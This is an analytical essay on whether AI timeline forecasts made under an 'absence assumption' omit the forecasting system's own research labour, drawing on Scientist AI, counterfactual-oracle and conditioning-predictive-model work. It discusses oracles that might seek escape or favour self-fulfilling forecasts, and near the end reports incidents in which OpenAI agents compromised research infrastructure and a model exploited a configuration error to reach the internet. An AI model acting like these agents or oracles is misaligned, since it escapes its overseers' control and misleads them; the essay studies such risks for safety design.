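# AI timeline forecasts that leave out the forecasting system's own research work

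## The forecaster and the two ways it changes what it forecasts

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. Suppose a laboratory asks its best model to forecast when AI systems will carry out AI research without human help, while several thousand copies of that model are writing the laboratory's research code. The system is then both forecasting AI progress and helping to cause it. There are respectable safety reasons for telling an AI forecaster to predict the world as if the forecaster were absent, so that its answers cannot bring about what they predict. But a forecast made this way may also leave out the copies' research work, and so put the date too late.

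In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor autonomously. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this forecast among the best evidence for an acceleration. Clark's figure is a single point on a distribution, and a full forecast would give a probability for every year. AI systems now do forecasting work too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches a large body of documents and answers the same question many times, because single runs are unstable. A supervising agent then looks for further evidence and reconciles the differences between the answers.

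### A statement in, a probability out

The instruction to forecast as if the forecaster were absent appears in the plans for Scientist AI, a proposed AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing it.

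The central component of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. To get a timeline forecast, one enters "AI systems will carry out AI research without human help by the end of 2028", then the same sentence for 2029, 2030 and so on. The resulting probabilities give the distribution over dates.

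Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the answer as Q(y | x), the probability of statement y in context x. Training pushes Q towards a target that Bayes' rule fixes:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here P_0 is a broad starting distribution over explanations of the world, and D_n is a dataset of n records. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run, so later events can't change the target. Most text enters the dataset as a record of who said what. Clark's 60% would be recorded as the fact that Clark gave that number in May 2026, and the Predictor would assess whether he is right in light of everything else.

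Much of this has not been built. Bengio and colleagues state what preparing the dataset must achieve but leave the algorithm for later. In an April 2026 interview with Bengio, Robert Wiblin reported that LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier-scale version would need billions. The problem would arise even if LawZero failed, because anyone can tell an ordinary language model to forecast as though that model did not exist. Here, "predictor" in lower case means any AI system in that role.

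### Why a forecaster might favour the answer that comes true

LawZero uses a football example to explain why anyone would want a forecaster to leave itself out of its forecasts. A player who represents Brazil at the World Cup, and who also has to predict how Brazil will do, has a stake in the prediction being accurate. An easy way to make it accurate is to predict a defeat and then play badly.

An AI oracle, a system that only answers questions, cannot act directly to make its forecasts come true, but people who act on its answers may do so. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either forecast comes true once people have read it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a prediction a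 fixed point, meaning that the prediction equals what the forecaster believes, given that the forecaster has made that prediction.

When there are several fixed points, a forecaster with a stake in accuracy will favour the one with the lowest expected penalty. The quadratic score, a common penalty for forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). At a fixed point the event happens with probability p, so the expected penalty is p(1 − p). Suppose that a published 50% for some AI milestone leaves investors unmoved, so that the chance stays at 50%, while a published 90% attracts enough money to make the chance 90%. Both answers are honest, since each matches the chance that results from publishing it, but the expected penalty is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A training process that compares forecasts with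 what happened after people read them will therefore favour the 90% answer and the investment boom that comes with it, although nobody chose the boom. Rubi and Johannes take this argument further and suggest that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence.

The remedy in the 2026 design is consequence-invariance, the requirement that training never rewards a predictor for what its deployed answers cause. Bengio and colleagues apply it to the training objective, the rule for updating the model, and the choice of which saved version to keep. The requirement covers that choice because a laboratory that kept the version with the best record on live forecasts would be selecting, in part, for self-fulfilling forecasts. A future training run may still use a larger dataset that includes later events as ordinary records.

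A consequence-invariant Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, because consequence-invariance is a rule about training. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to handle questions of the form "how probable is y if the system releases the value q?", and they describe how to look for a value that stays correct after the system releases it.

The absence assumption is a separate device, an instruction or design feature that makes a predictor forecast a world without its answer, without itself or without any system like it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested that predictions could refer to a simulated world in which Scientist AI "either does not exist or does not affect the rest of the world". Their example was an election forecast that influences the election. In a world where the forecast influences nothing, no answer can make itself true, so the predictor never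 has to choose between fixed points. They offered this as an extra precaution against hidden agency that an operator can switch on, so Scientist AI leaves itself out of its forecasts only when someone asks it to.

### The answer effect and the labour effect

The football player, the stock-market oracle and the election forecast all change the world, either through the forecast itself or to make the forecast come true. An oracle changes the world through its readers, and the change caused by people reading a forecast is called its answer effect. In the laboratory of the opening case, a forecast of full automation within eighteen months might lead management to buy more chips or a government to step in, so the effect can make the forecast either more or less likely to come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that we want the answer effect of a warning to work against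 the prediction, because a forecast of disaster is useful when people read it and prevent the disaster.

The thousands of copies writing code also affect the date. The change in AI progress caused by the system's research work is the labour effect. It would occur even if the laboratory had never asked for a forecast, because it does not depend on anyone reading one.

If the laboratory deleted the forecast before anyone saw it, the answer effect would disappear but the labour effect would not change, because the copies would still write code and the experiments would still run.

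The literature on oracles had little reason to make this distinction, because the labour effect is negligible in its standard examples. An election forecaster, for instance, does not cast enough votes to change the result. Wiblin compared the Predictor to a weather model, which predicts the weather without preferring any outcome. The comparison fits the Predictor's goals but not its causal effects. A weather model can leave itself out of tomorrow's forecast without losing accuracy, since computing the forecast does not affect the weather. A model that writes research code and then forecasts research is more like a large wind farm forecasting the local wind, which its own turbines slow.

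### When the labour consists of answers

For a coding agent, cancelling the forecast's influence while leaving the code alone looks like a simple repair. This is harder with Scientist AI, because it works by answering questions.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the future system as a tool that accelerates research by supplying hypotheses and probabilistic reasoning. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, Scientist AI holds a range of competing theories about some data and proposes experiments to help decide between them. People run or simulate the experiments, the results enlarge the dataset, and the cycle repeats. At each step, the AI produces an output that somebody reads and uses. One of the three main uses Bengio and colleagues foresaw was helping to build even smarter AI systems more safely, so these outputs would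 contribute to AI progress itself.

A rule that excludes the effects of all the system's answers therefore also excludes the effects of its work. "Does not affect the rest of the world", read literally, is such a rule. Turning the Predictor into an agent would not change this. Bengio told Wiblin that one can derive a policy from the Predictor by asking it how likely a given action is to achieve a goal. The agent's actions would then depend on the Predictor's answers, so a world without those answers would also lack the actions.

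A narrower rule would do better, and the 2026 design already contains the parts for one. Before Scientist AI releases an answer, a guardrail compares the predicted chance of some harm if the answer goes out with the chance if the system withholds it. Bengio and colleagues define the comparison at two scales. For a single release, they withhold one answer while the rule for all other questions stays as it was. For the system as a whole, they compare its normal operation with a policy of withholding every answer to every question. They use both comparisons to measure harm, and carrying them over to timelines is an inference, though a short one. Put "AI research runs without human help by 2030" in the place of the harm:

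- P(milestone by 2030 | the system withholds this forecast only) removes the answer effect of the forecast and keeps the research work.
- P(milestone by 2030 | the system withholds every answer) removes both.

The gap between the two probabilities is the labour effect plus the answer effects of any other forecasts the system has issued. An operator who wants to avoid self-fulfilling prophecies about the milestone may need only the first line. An operator who worries that many related forecasts might together steer the world has a reason to ask for the second, though it also leaves out the effect of the system's labour.

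### The omission error

The omission error is the forecast date under the absence assumption minus the date that the same predictor would give with its own work counted. Taking medians:

omission error = median date (absent) − median date (own work counted)

If a predictor puts the milestone at 2034 in a world without itself and at 2031 with its own work included, the omission error is three years. A positive error means the absence assumption makes the forecast later. The error is the difference between two forecasts from the same predictor and doesn't measure their accuracy, so a predictor can have an omission error of zero and still be badly wrong about AI.

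The strongest version of the claim is that this error is large, always makes the forecast dates too late, and is worst in the forecasts that matter most. A forecaster that leaves out its own work is leaving out one of the main sources of AI research labour. The error compounds, because a better model speeds up work on its successor, which speeds up work on the next model. The error also grows with the quality of the forecaster. A weak model contributes little to research, so leaving itself out barely changes its forecast, but the model whose judgement a laboratory most wants is probably doing much of that laboratory's research.

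The middle step has some support. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Human forecasters also treat AI's research ability as affecting the pace of progress. Superforecasters, generalists skilled at prediction, gave only an 8% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. A forecaster who assumes such systems won't exist will probably give an estimate closer to the lower figure.

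The rest is more doubtful. If one laboratory's model disappeared, other models might do most of its work. It is also uncertain how much AI labour speeds up progress, if at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that growing automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present speed, and that the most informative data on the question are proprietary to the laboratories.

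It seems clear that training the forecaster better would not fix the problem. Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) contains a small experiment with the same structure. They trained an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only episodes in which they had erased its answer before anyone could read it. In the other episodes, the answer affected the result, and the actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 without the oracle, and the oracle correctly predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. With more training, the oracle became very good at predicting profits when its answers were erased, but its error when people read them never went to zero. This experiment tested an answer effect, but a missing labour effect should behave the same way, since in both cases the forecaster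 gives a good answer about a world that is not ours.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a statement or measurement of the omission error. Rubi and Johannes came closest, in 2023. They considered an oracle that answers for a world in which it does not exist, and noticed that people in that world would want to build another one. Ruling that out requires assuming a world where nobody can build an oracle at all, which differs so much from ours that some answers about it are no longer useful. They wrote that this world might still produce good alignment research, but would not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of AGI. A date for AGI seems at least as affected by this problem as a policy for delaying it. However, they focused on how useful and safe the answers would be, and did not ask how many years of AI progress the missing system would have contributed.

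The claim combines two literatures. Work on oracles and self-fulfilling predictions studies forecasters that influence the world through their readers. Work on automated AI research counts the labour of AI systems, but its forecasters are people or economic models outside the research process. That separation may not last. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that AI progress is especially hard to forecast when it involves recursive improvement loops, and predicts that forecasting it will become a continuing and resource-intensive activity at frontier laboratories. If those laboratories hand most of their research to their models, they would probably hand over the forecasting too.

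## What it means to forecast as if the system were absent

Anyone who wants a forecast that leaves out the forecasting system has to decide how much to remove from the imagined world. The smallest change is to assume that one of the system's answers goes unread. A larger change is to remove the whole system, and the largest is to remove every powerful AI.

In the opening case, the date when AI research is automated depends on people's reactions to the forecast, the research code that the copies write, the later models that result from that code, other companies' models, and the work of human researchers with their chips and money. Each version of the absence assumption excludes a different part of this list.

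### Nobody reads the answer

The mildest version comes from the counterfactual oracle, a design proposed in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which is another version of the paper with the 26 fictional companies. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, as a worst case, that the oracle has the goal of escaping its operators' control and that at least one of its possible answers would get somebody to release it. They wanted a design in which the oracle gains from giving a correct answer but not from giving one that gets it released.

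1. The operators ask about a quantity F that a machine can check later, for example whether an AI system passes a stated test by the end of 2027.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. Usually, the operators then shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read the answer.
4. With some small probability, an erasure event happens instead, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer came.

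In symbols, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the value it really expects. A common example is −(F − o)². Since the reward is zero whenever people read the answer, the oracle does best by reporting E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't change F, so there is only one best answer.

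The format suits timeline forecasts because several questions, such as "by 2028" and "by 2029", can share one erasure event. Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a reward under which the oracle names the most likely value of a variable, such as a year, and its probability.

Their experiment with the fictional companies used a simple network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was the company the question was about. In erased episodes, company number i earned 26 − i, so the profits ran from 25 down to 0.

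The rules of the experiment determine how much error must remain when people read the predictions. A network that has perfectly learned the profits in erased episodes predicts p, but when people read that prediction, the company earns 0.7p + 0.6p = 1.3p. Over the 26 companies, the mean squared error is about 19, equivalent to missing by 4.4 when the average prediction is 12.5. Further training on erased episodes would not reduce this error.

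The experiment had no labour effect, but suppose the network also did the companies' bookkeeping, and this work raised every profit by 2 whether or not the network's prediction was erased. The profits in the erased episodes would then include the extra 2, so the network would learn to include it in its predictions.

The laboratory's forecasts would work the same way, because the automatic system scores an erased forecast against an outcome that the copies' research code helps to determine. Such a forecast excludes only the effect of its own answer, so it still accounts for the copies' labour and the later models that result from it.

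This kind of training is slow. If erasure happens 1% of the time, a thousand questions yield about ten training cases, and a question about 2031 can't yield one until 2031. Rubi and Johannes call such training expensive and time-consuming. In practice, a laboratory would have to train the system on short-range questions and hope that what it learns carries over to long-range ones.

The design can also fail if operators ask again after an erasure, so Armstrong and O'Rourke warn them not to put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. It would then report E(F | E₁) instead of the value the operators wanted, E(F | E₁, E₂), which assumes that nobody reads either answer. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to break this rule, because people who want an answer to an important question will rephrase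 the question until they get one.

Even a disciplined laboratory can't remove the influence of other laboratories' forecasts. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but knows that people will read the other's. The only stable outcome is a pair of answers that remain correct once people have read them, so the problem of self-fulfilling prophecy returns. Every frontier laboratory has reason to ask when AI research will be automated, so the same problem seems likely to arise with that question.

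Heitzig (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. The answer assumes that we never learn it. That assumption is false once we read the answer, and we knew it would be when we asked. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a different world from the one we are in. Heitzig adds that people consult an oracle precisely in order to be informed, and so influenced, by its answer.

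How much this matters for a date depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a class of "top answer preserving" questions for which it doesn't matter. For these questions, the oracle picks from a fixed list, and publishing its pick doesn't change which answer is best. "In which year will AI systems carry out AI research without human help?" belongs to this class unless publishing the answer makes a different year the most likely one. A forecast that set off a crash programme or a moratorium could do that, but an ordinary forecast inside one company probably could not.

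### The system does not exist, or nothing it produces has any effect

Removing the whole system removes the labour effect too. Its copies write no code and suggest no experiments, and nobody reacts to any of its forecasts. If the system never existed, the laboratory also loses the money that customers paid for it, some of which would have gone into chips and salaries.

The effect on later models is less clear. Suppose the copies are writing the training code for next year's model. Without them, people and older models could still build it, but probably later, which would also delay everything that model contributes. On a strict reading of "no effect", next year's model can't contain anything the copies wrote, and the delay carries over to every successor. On a loose reading, the predictor removes the copies but keeps next year's model on schedule, so the forecast leaves out much less of their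 effect. The instruction "assume that you do not exist" doesn't specify which reading the predictor should use.

A system that does not exist also differs from one that has no effect. The milestone should arrive later if the system exists but has no effect, because the laboratory still pays for it and it fills a data centre whose chips could otherwise be used for other models or for experiments.

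The operator must also specify when the absence begins. If the copies have been working since March, the laboratory is already using code they wrote. If the operator tells the predictor to assume that the copies have no effect from today, that code stays in the scenario. Telling it to assume that they never existed removes the code and makes it forecast from a past that contradicts its own records.

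Erasure events can't supply training cases for this, because they hide one output while the rest of the system's work continues. A laboratory could extend the lottery by withdrawing the system from randomly chosen research teams for several months, then training the predictor on what those teams achieve. These would be real cases of research without the system, but each would involve a single team in a world where other teams still had the system and shared their results. Records from before the system's release cover a whole world without it, though at an earlier stage of AI research. The predictor would have to generalise from one kind of case or the other. Rubi and Johannes also mention giving a generative model a description of the altered world and letting it continue from there, but they note that this works only if the model generalises in the desired way.

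Rubi and Johannes also distinguish two designs for an oracle that forecasts as if it were absent. In the first, the oracle has information about the real world, including its own existence, but its objective is to predict a different world. In the second, its designers have removed the information that people will see its predictions. Rubi and Johannes prefer the second design for safety, because an AI that is unaware it can affect the world is easier to keep harmless. They think it is much harder to build, since a system might infer its own existence from something as simple as "machines can make predictions". Censoring the training data thoroughly enough would also remove much of the evidence about recent AI progress, so a timeline forecast would probably be poor even for the world without the system.

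Rubi and Johannes also suggest replacing the absent system with a simple stand-in, an oracle that always gives the same probabilities. People in the imagined world would then feel less pressure to look for another oracle, and that world would stay closer to ours. But this stand-in would write no research code, so to keep the system's labour in the forecast, the operator would have to specify one that also does the system's research.

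### No powerful AI exists

The most drastic assumption comes from a worry about imitation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how to get useful work out of a model that only makes predictions. For example, a user can describe a researcher starting a project and have the model predict what that researcher will have produced a year later. If the researcher would produce good work, a good prediction of it is also good research.

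But by that time an AI may be doing the researcher's writing. The model would then be predicting another AI's output, perhaps without the user knowing, and if that AI were malign, an accurate prediction could be harmful too. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, whom one probably shouldn't trust either. Their main remedy is to choose the conditions carefully so that the model predicts humans rather than malign AIs. The most thorough way to do that would be to have it predict a world without powerful AI.

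Rubi and Johannes arrive at their world without oracles through different reasoning. As their semiconductor example shows, removing one oracle does little when there are many, because the rest can still settle on a fixed point by predicting each other.

If a timeline forecast assumes that no powerful AI exists in any year, the probability that AI systems carry out AI research without human help is zero for every year, which leaves nothing to forecast. A weaker version assumes that no powerful AI exists today but that people may build it later. This version can produce a date, but it excludes the work done by every company's models and the investment those models have attracted. The forecast therefore estimates how long people would take to rebuild the field from some earlier point.

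That date depends heavily on which systems the operator rules out. Rubi and Johannes admit that they have no clean definition of an oracle. Many existing systems make predictions, some of them self-fulfilling, as in a stock market flash crash, and people can create an asset bubble without any machine. If the operator rules out every model that can write working code, the field has to restart from where it was several years ago. Ruling out only models that can run a research project alone leaves most of today's coding help in place. The two dates could be years apart even though they rest on the same evidence about AI.

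The assumption is much less of a problem for the uses that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. A proof that a researcher writes in a world without AI is just as valid in ours.

It is also the hardest assumption to train. Rubi and Johannes point out that no training cases exist, because no lottery can select a question to be resolved in a world where oracles are impossible. Old records come closest, but they describe a world in which people could build AI and soon did. No one can check the answers afterwards, either. They therefore fear that training may push the oracle towards imagined worlds that are less accurate but easier to predict.

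### Conditioning and intervening

A forecaster can imagine a world without the system in two ways, and they can give very different dates. The first is to condition on the system's absence, which means treating its absence as evidence and giving more weight to worlds in which the system would be absent. The second is to intervene, which means removing the system while leaving the causes that led to it unchanged.

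Hubinger and colleagues use buried treasure to illustrate how conditioning on a future event changes beliefs about the past. If we know that somebody will discover treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we infer that it was already there yesterday. A predictor that conditions on "this system was never built" also revises its view of the past. It might infer that the laboratory ran out of money, that the method failed, or that AI research was harder than people thought. Any of these would delay the milestone for reasons unrelated to the loss of the system's own research work.

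A small example with invented numbers shows how the two errors differ. Suppose AI research is either fast or slow, with a 50% chance of each before we know whether the laboratory has built its system. The laboratory has a 90% chance of building it if research is fast and a 30% chance if research is slow. Without the system's work, the milestone arrives in 2032 if research is fast and in 2040 if it is slow. The system's work brings either date forward by two years.

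The laboratory has in fact built the system, which is evidence that research is fast. By Bayes' rule the chance of fast research is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. If the predictor instead learns that the laboratory never built the system, the chance is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 12.5%. Averaging the dates gives:

| World that the predictor forecasts | Chance that research is fast | Average date |
|---|---|---|
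| The system exists and works | 75% | 2032 |
| An intervention removes the system | 75% | 2034 |
| "Given that the system was never built" | 12.5% | 2039 |

The intervention moves the date by two years, which is exactly the time the system's work saved. Conditioning moves it by seven years. The extra five years appear because conditioning makes the predictor estimate that research is slow, when real-world evidence suggests it is fast.

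The predictor gets 2034 only if it removes the system's work but keeps the evidence from the system's existence. If it also discards that evidence and returns to a 50% chance of fast research, the average date is 2036.

Conditioning on the system's absence won't always make the forecast date later, because the date also depends on why the predictor thinks the system is absent. The more the predictor knows, the more unusual that explanation may have to be. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that learns that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about him, it might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If it knows that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake. Similarly, a predictor with thousands of records about a released AI model needs an unusual explanation for why that model never existed. It might infer that a war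 cut off the supply of chips, which would delay the milestone, or that a rival released something so much better that the laboratory gave up, which would bring the milestone forward.

Erasure events avoid this problem because a lottery decides which answers go unread. Learning that the lottery erased an answer gives no information about how research is going, so conditioning on the erasure has the same result as intervening. This would no longer hold if operators erased only the forecasts that alarmed them.

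Heitzig similarly points out that, for an oracle's reports, the distinction between conditioning and intervening matters only when the predictor models the process that generates its own report. If somebody supplies hypothetical reports from outside, the two coincide. A frontier model's existence is harder to separate from its causes, because it depends on money, talent and the state of research, which also affect when the milestone arrives.

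When an operator tells an ordinary language model to forecast as though it didn't exist, it is hard to tell whether the model will remove only its own work or also imagine a field that has been struggling for years. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a prompt conditions a model on an observation, such as the appearance of a certain text, and cannot condition it directly on a fact. A text stating that a well-known AI model was never built might be alternative history or the work of a badly informed writer, and the model may continue it accordingly. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure whether models fine-tuned with human feedback are still best understood as predictors of this kind.

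### What the Scientist AI papers specify

In the 2025 plan for Scientist AI, the operator can add an absence assumption to the query, for instance that somebody deletes the output immediately. The assumption may cover one output or everything the system produces, and only the second removes the system's work from the forecast. The plan treats both as ways of sandboxing the AI.

The plan requires only that such a query be consistent. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the condition has probability zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so a hidden agent could choose one. The plan therefore has a guardrail reject contradictory queries and allows it to reject very improbable ones. If the predictor's dataset documents the system in detail, the guardrail might well reject a query that denies the system ever existed, but a query in which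 somebody deletes the next answer contradicts nothing in the dataset.

To stop a hidden agent from working out its own situation, the plan first recommends leaving any reference to the AI out of the query, and adding the sandbox condition only where that is not entirely possible. This is much harder for AI timelines than for a question about rain in Montreal, because Scientist AI would itself be one of the AI systems in question. An operator who followed this advice could easily end up adding the absence assumption to AI timeline questions in particular, where the system's missing research labour matters most.

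A query about the state of AI research in 2030 is about the real 2030, including any research that Scientist AI has helped with by then, even if the query never mentions Scientist AI. The forecast excludes that work only if the operator adds a condition that removes it.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues include the Predictor's deployed outputs among the variables of the world it models, so it can forecast the effects of its own answers. An operator can set these outputs by intervention, and they require that the intervention change only the Predictor's beliefs about the future. In the invented example, an order to withhold every answer from today onward would leave the chance of fast research at 75%, and so avoid the extra five years. To teach the Predictor this, they suggest creating toy situations in which a prediction affects the outcome, and adding the results to the dataset.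 The intervention covers answers the system will release in future, but a query that also removes the system from the past would need something more.

The 2026 design also relies less on absence for its safety. Bengio and colleagues say they draw on earlier work on counterfactual disconnection, but that their more fundamental approach is to train the AI so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Rubi and Johannes give a reason to favor this approach. They compare a counterfactual oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress friends. Similarly, an oracle can predict an imaginary world and use its prediction to influence the real one. On their account, a counterfactual question adds safety only to the extent that it makes the oracle blind to the consequences of its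 answer.

The omission isn't built into Scientist AI in either paper. Two operators could ask the same Predictor when a milestone will be reached and get different dates because only one of them included the condition that the Predictor's outputs have no influence on the world.

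## Whether leaving the system out must make the forecast too slow

In the example with fast and slow research, an intervention that removed the system made the date two years later. It did so because the example assumed that the system's work saved two years and that nothing else changed. The general claim, that the absence assumption always puts the date too late, rests on four premises:

1. The system's work speeds up AI research.
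2. The forecast does not already contain that work by some other route.
3. No other system would do the work if this one were missing.
4. Nothing the system does slows AI progress by as much as its work speeds it up.

If any one of these assumptions is false, the forecast may not be too slow. If the system's work doesn't speed up research, leaving it out doesn't change the date. A forecast that extends a past trend may already include the system's work. If a rival's model would have written the same code in the same month, removing the system doesn't change the date either. And if the system saves six months of research but causes a one-year halt, it delays the milestone by six months, so a forecast that leaves it out is six months too early.

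As a rough sum, in months:

omission error ≈ time the work saves − the part the forecast already contains − the part other systems would do − the delay the system causes

Several modest deductions can cancel a large saving. Suppose the system's work saves 12 months, but the trend already includes 5 of those months, other models would have saved 4 anyway, and the system's incidents cause 3 months of delay. Leaving the system out then causes no error, even though it is a productive researcher. The weaker claim that the forecast will usually be late requires only that the deductions usually total less than the saving.

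The premise that the work helps has reasonable support. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its internal data fit its researchers' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Whether rivals would supply the same work depends mainly on how far behind they are. The other two premises concern the forecasting method and the harm the system does to its own laboratory's schedule.

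### Help that the trend already contains

Many timeline forecasts extend a trend. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, for example, extends the growth of METR's time horizon to estimate when AI will outperform human programmers. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Such a trend already reflects whatever help earlier AI tools gave to the people developing AI, and extending the trend carries that help forward.

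An example with invented numbers shows when this is enough. Suppose that researchers working without AI add 10 points a year to some index of AI capability. They have no AI help in 2023, but successive versions of one system then make them 10% faster in 2024, 20% in 2025 and 30% in 2026, so the index rises by 10, 11, 12 and 13 points in those four years. At the end of 2026 the milestone is 60 points away. A predictor that extends the trend forecasts gains of 14 points in 2027, then 15, 16 and 17, which puts the milestone in November 2030.

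| The system's help from 2027 | Milestone arrives | Date from extending the trend | Error of the trend date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before (40%, 50%, 60%, 70%) | November 2030 | November 2030 | none |
| Grows faster (60%, 120%, 200%) | September 2029 | November 2030 | 14 months late |
| Stays at 30% | August 2031 | November 2030 | 9 months early |

If the system's help keeps growing at its past rate, the trend already includes all of it, and the predictor can get the right date without knowing anything about the system. If the help grows faster, the trend includes only part of it. A predictor that removed the system's help from the trend, and so assumed 10 points a year, would put the milestone at the end of 2032. In the second row, that is more than three years late, so using the full trend still removes about two of those three years of error.

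The last row covers a trend that comes partly from growing help. Extending that trend means assuming that the help will keep growing, so when it levels off, the forecast turns out to be too early.

The error in the second row also shrinks as new data arrive. Once the index has risen by 16 points in 2027 and 22 in 2028, anyone who refits the trend will get an earlier date. The error lasts only while AI's help with research keeps accelerating faster than refitting can correct for, so it is largest when AI starts to take over much of the research.

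A trend fitted to the years before 2026 probably captures less of the system's contribution now than it would have two years ago, because those years contain very little research work by AI agents. According to OpenAI, its median researcher (ranked by use of agents) used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. Before June, agents across the research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Running time is a poor measure of progress, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't keep pace with these figures.

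How much of the predictor's own work the forecast still includes also depends on how the predictor reasons. One that extends a curve will still include that work even if an operator has told it to assume the work doesn't exist, so it fails to follow the instruction but gives a more accurate date. A predictor that builds its forecast from causes, adding up researchers, chips and AI labour, can follow the instruction by setting its own labour to zero. The better model of AI progress therefore produces the larger omission error. This is awkward for Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues want to reason through explanations of the world.

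### When the system's presence slows progress

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, both times after incidents involving its own agents. In July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

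In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this second pause lasted 11 days.

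A forecast for a world without these models leaves out both their research and the pauses. In the worst case, all research at OpenAI would have stopped during both pauses, for 25 days in total. The models would make up for this over the other 340 days of the year if they made research about 7% faster (365/340 ≈ 1.07). So the pauses alone would make the forecast too fast instead of too slow only if the models' help were very small.

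They also stopped much less than all research. On 7 August, early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions on that model alone. OpenAI reports that in the following week, across the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2% because researchers used most of the freed chips for other models. The delay was probably larger than 2% suggests, because the earlier shutdown in July cut training much more sharply and an hour of computing on an older model may teach researchers less than an hour on the newest one.

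A pause at one company may not delay the field. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that while OpenAI was holding back, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. A forecast of when OpenAI will automate its research should therefore include the full delay from OpenAI's pauses, but a forecast of when any company will do so should count them only if OpenAI would have been first.

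Some of the burden continues after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running trained models) it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, a laboratory that used to run 100 units of inference can now run about 83. If its models were less capable, OpenAI would have had less reason to add this monitoring.

A true reversal would require a much bigger incident. Suppose an AI system's actions led governments to halt frontier training everywhere for a year. A system that made research 30% faster would need more than three years to make up the lost year. A forecast that left out the system, and therefore the halt, would be too early for any milestone that fell within those years. Nobody can rule this out, and a forecaster that counts its own work should also count its own accidents. An operator who left out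 only the system's research but kept its accidents would get the latest date of all.

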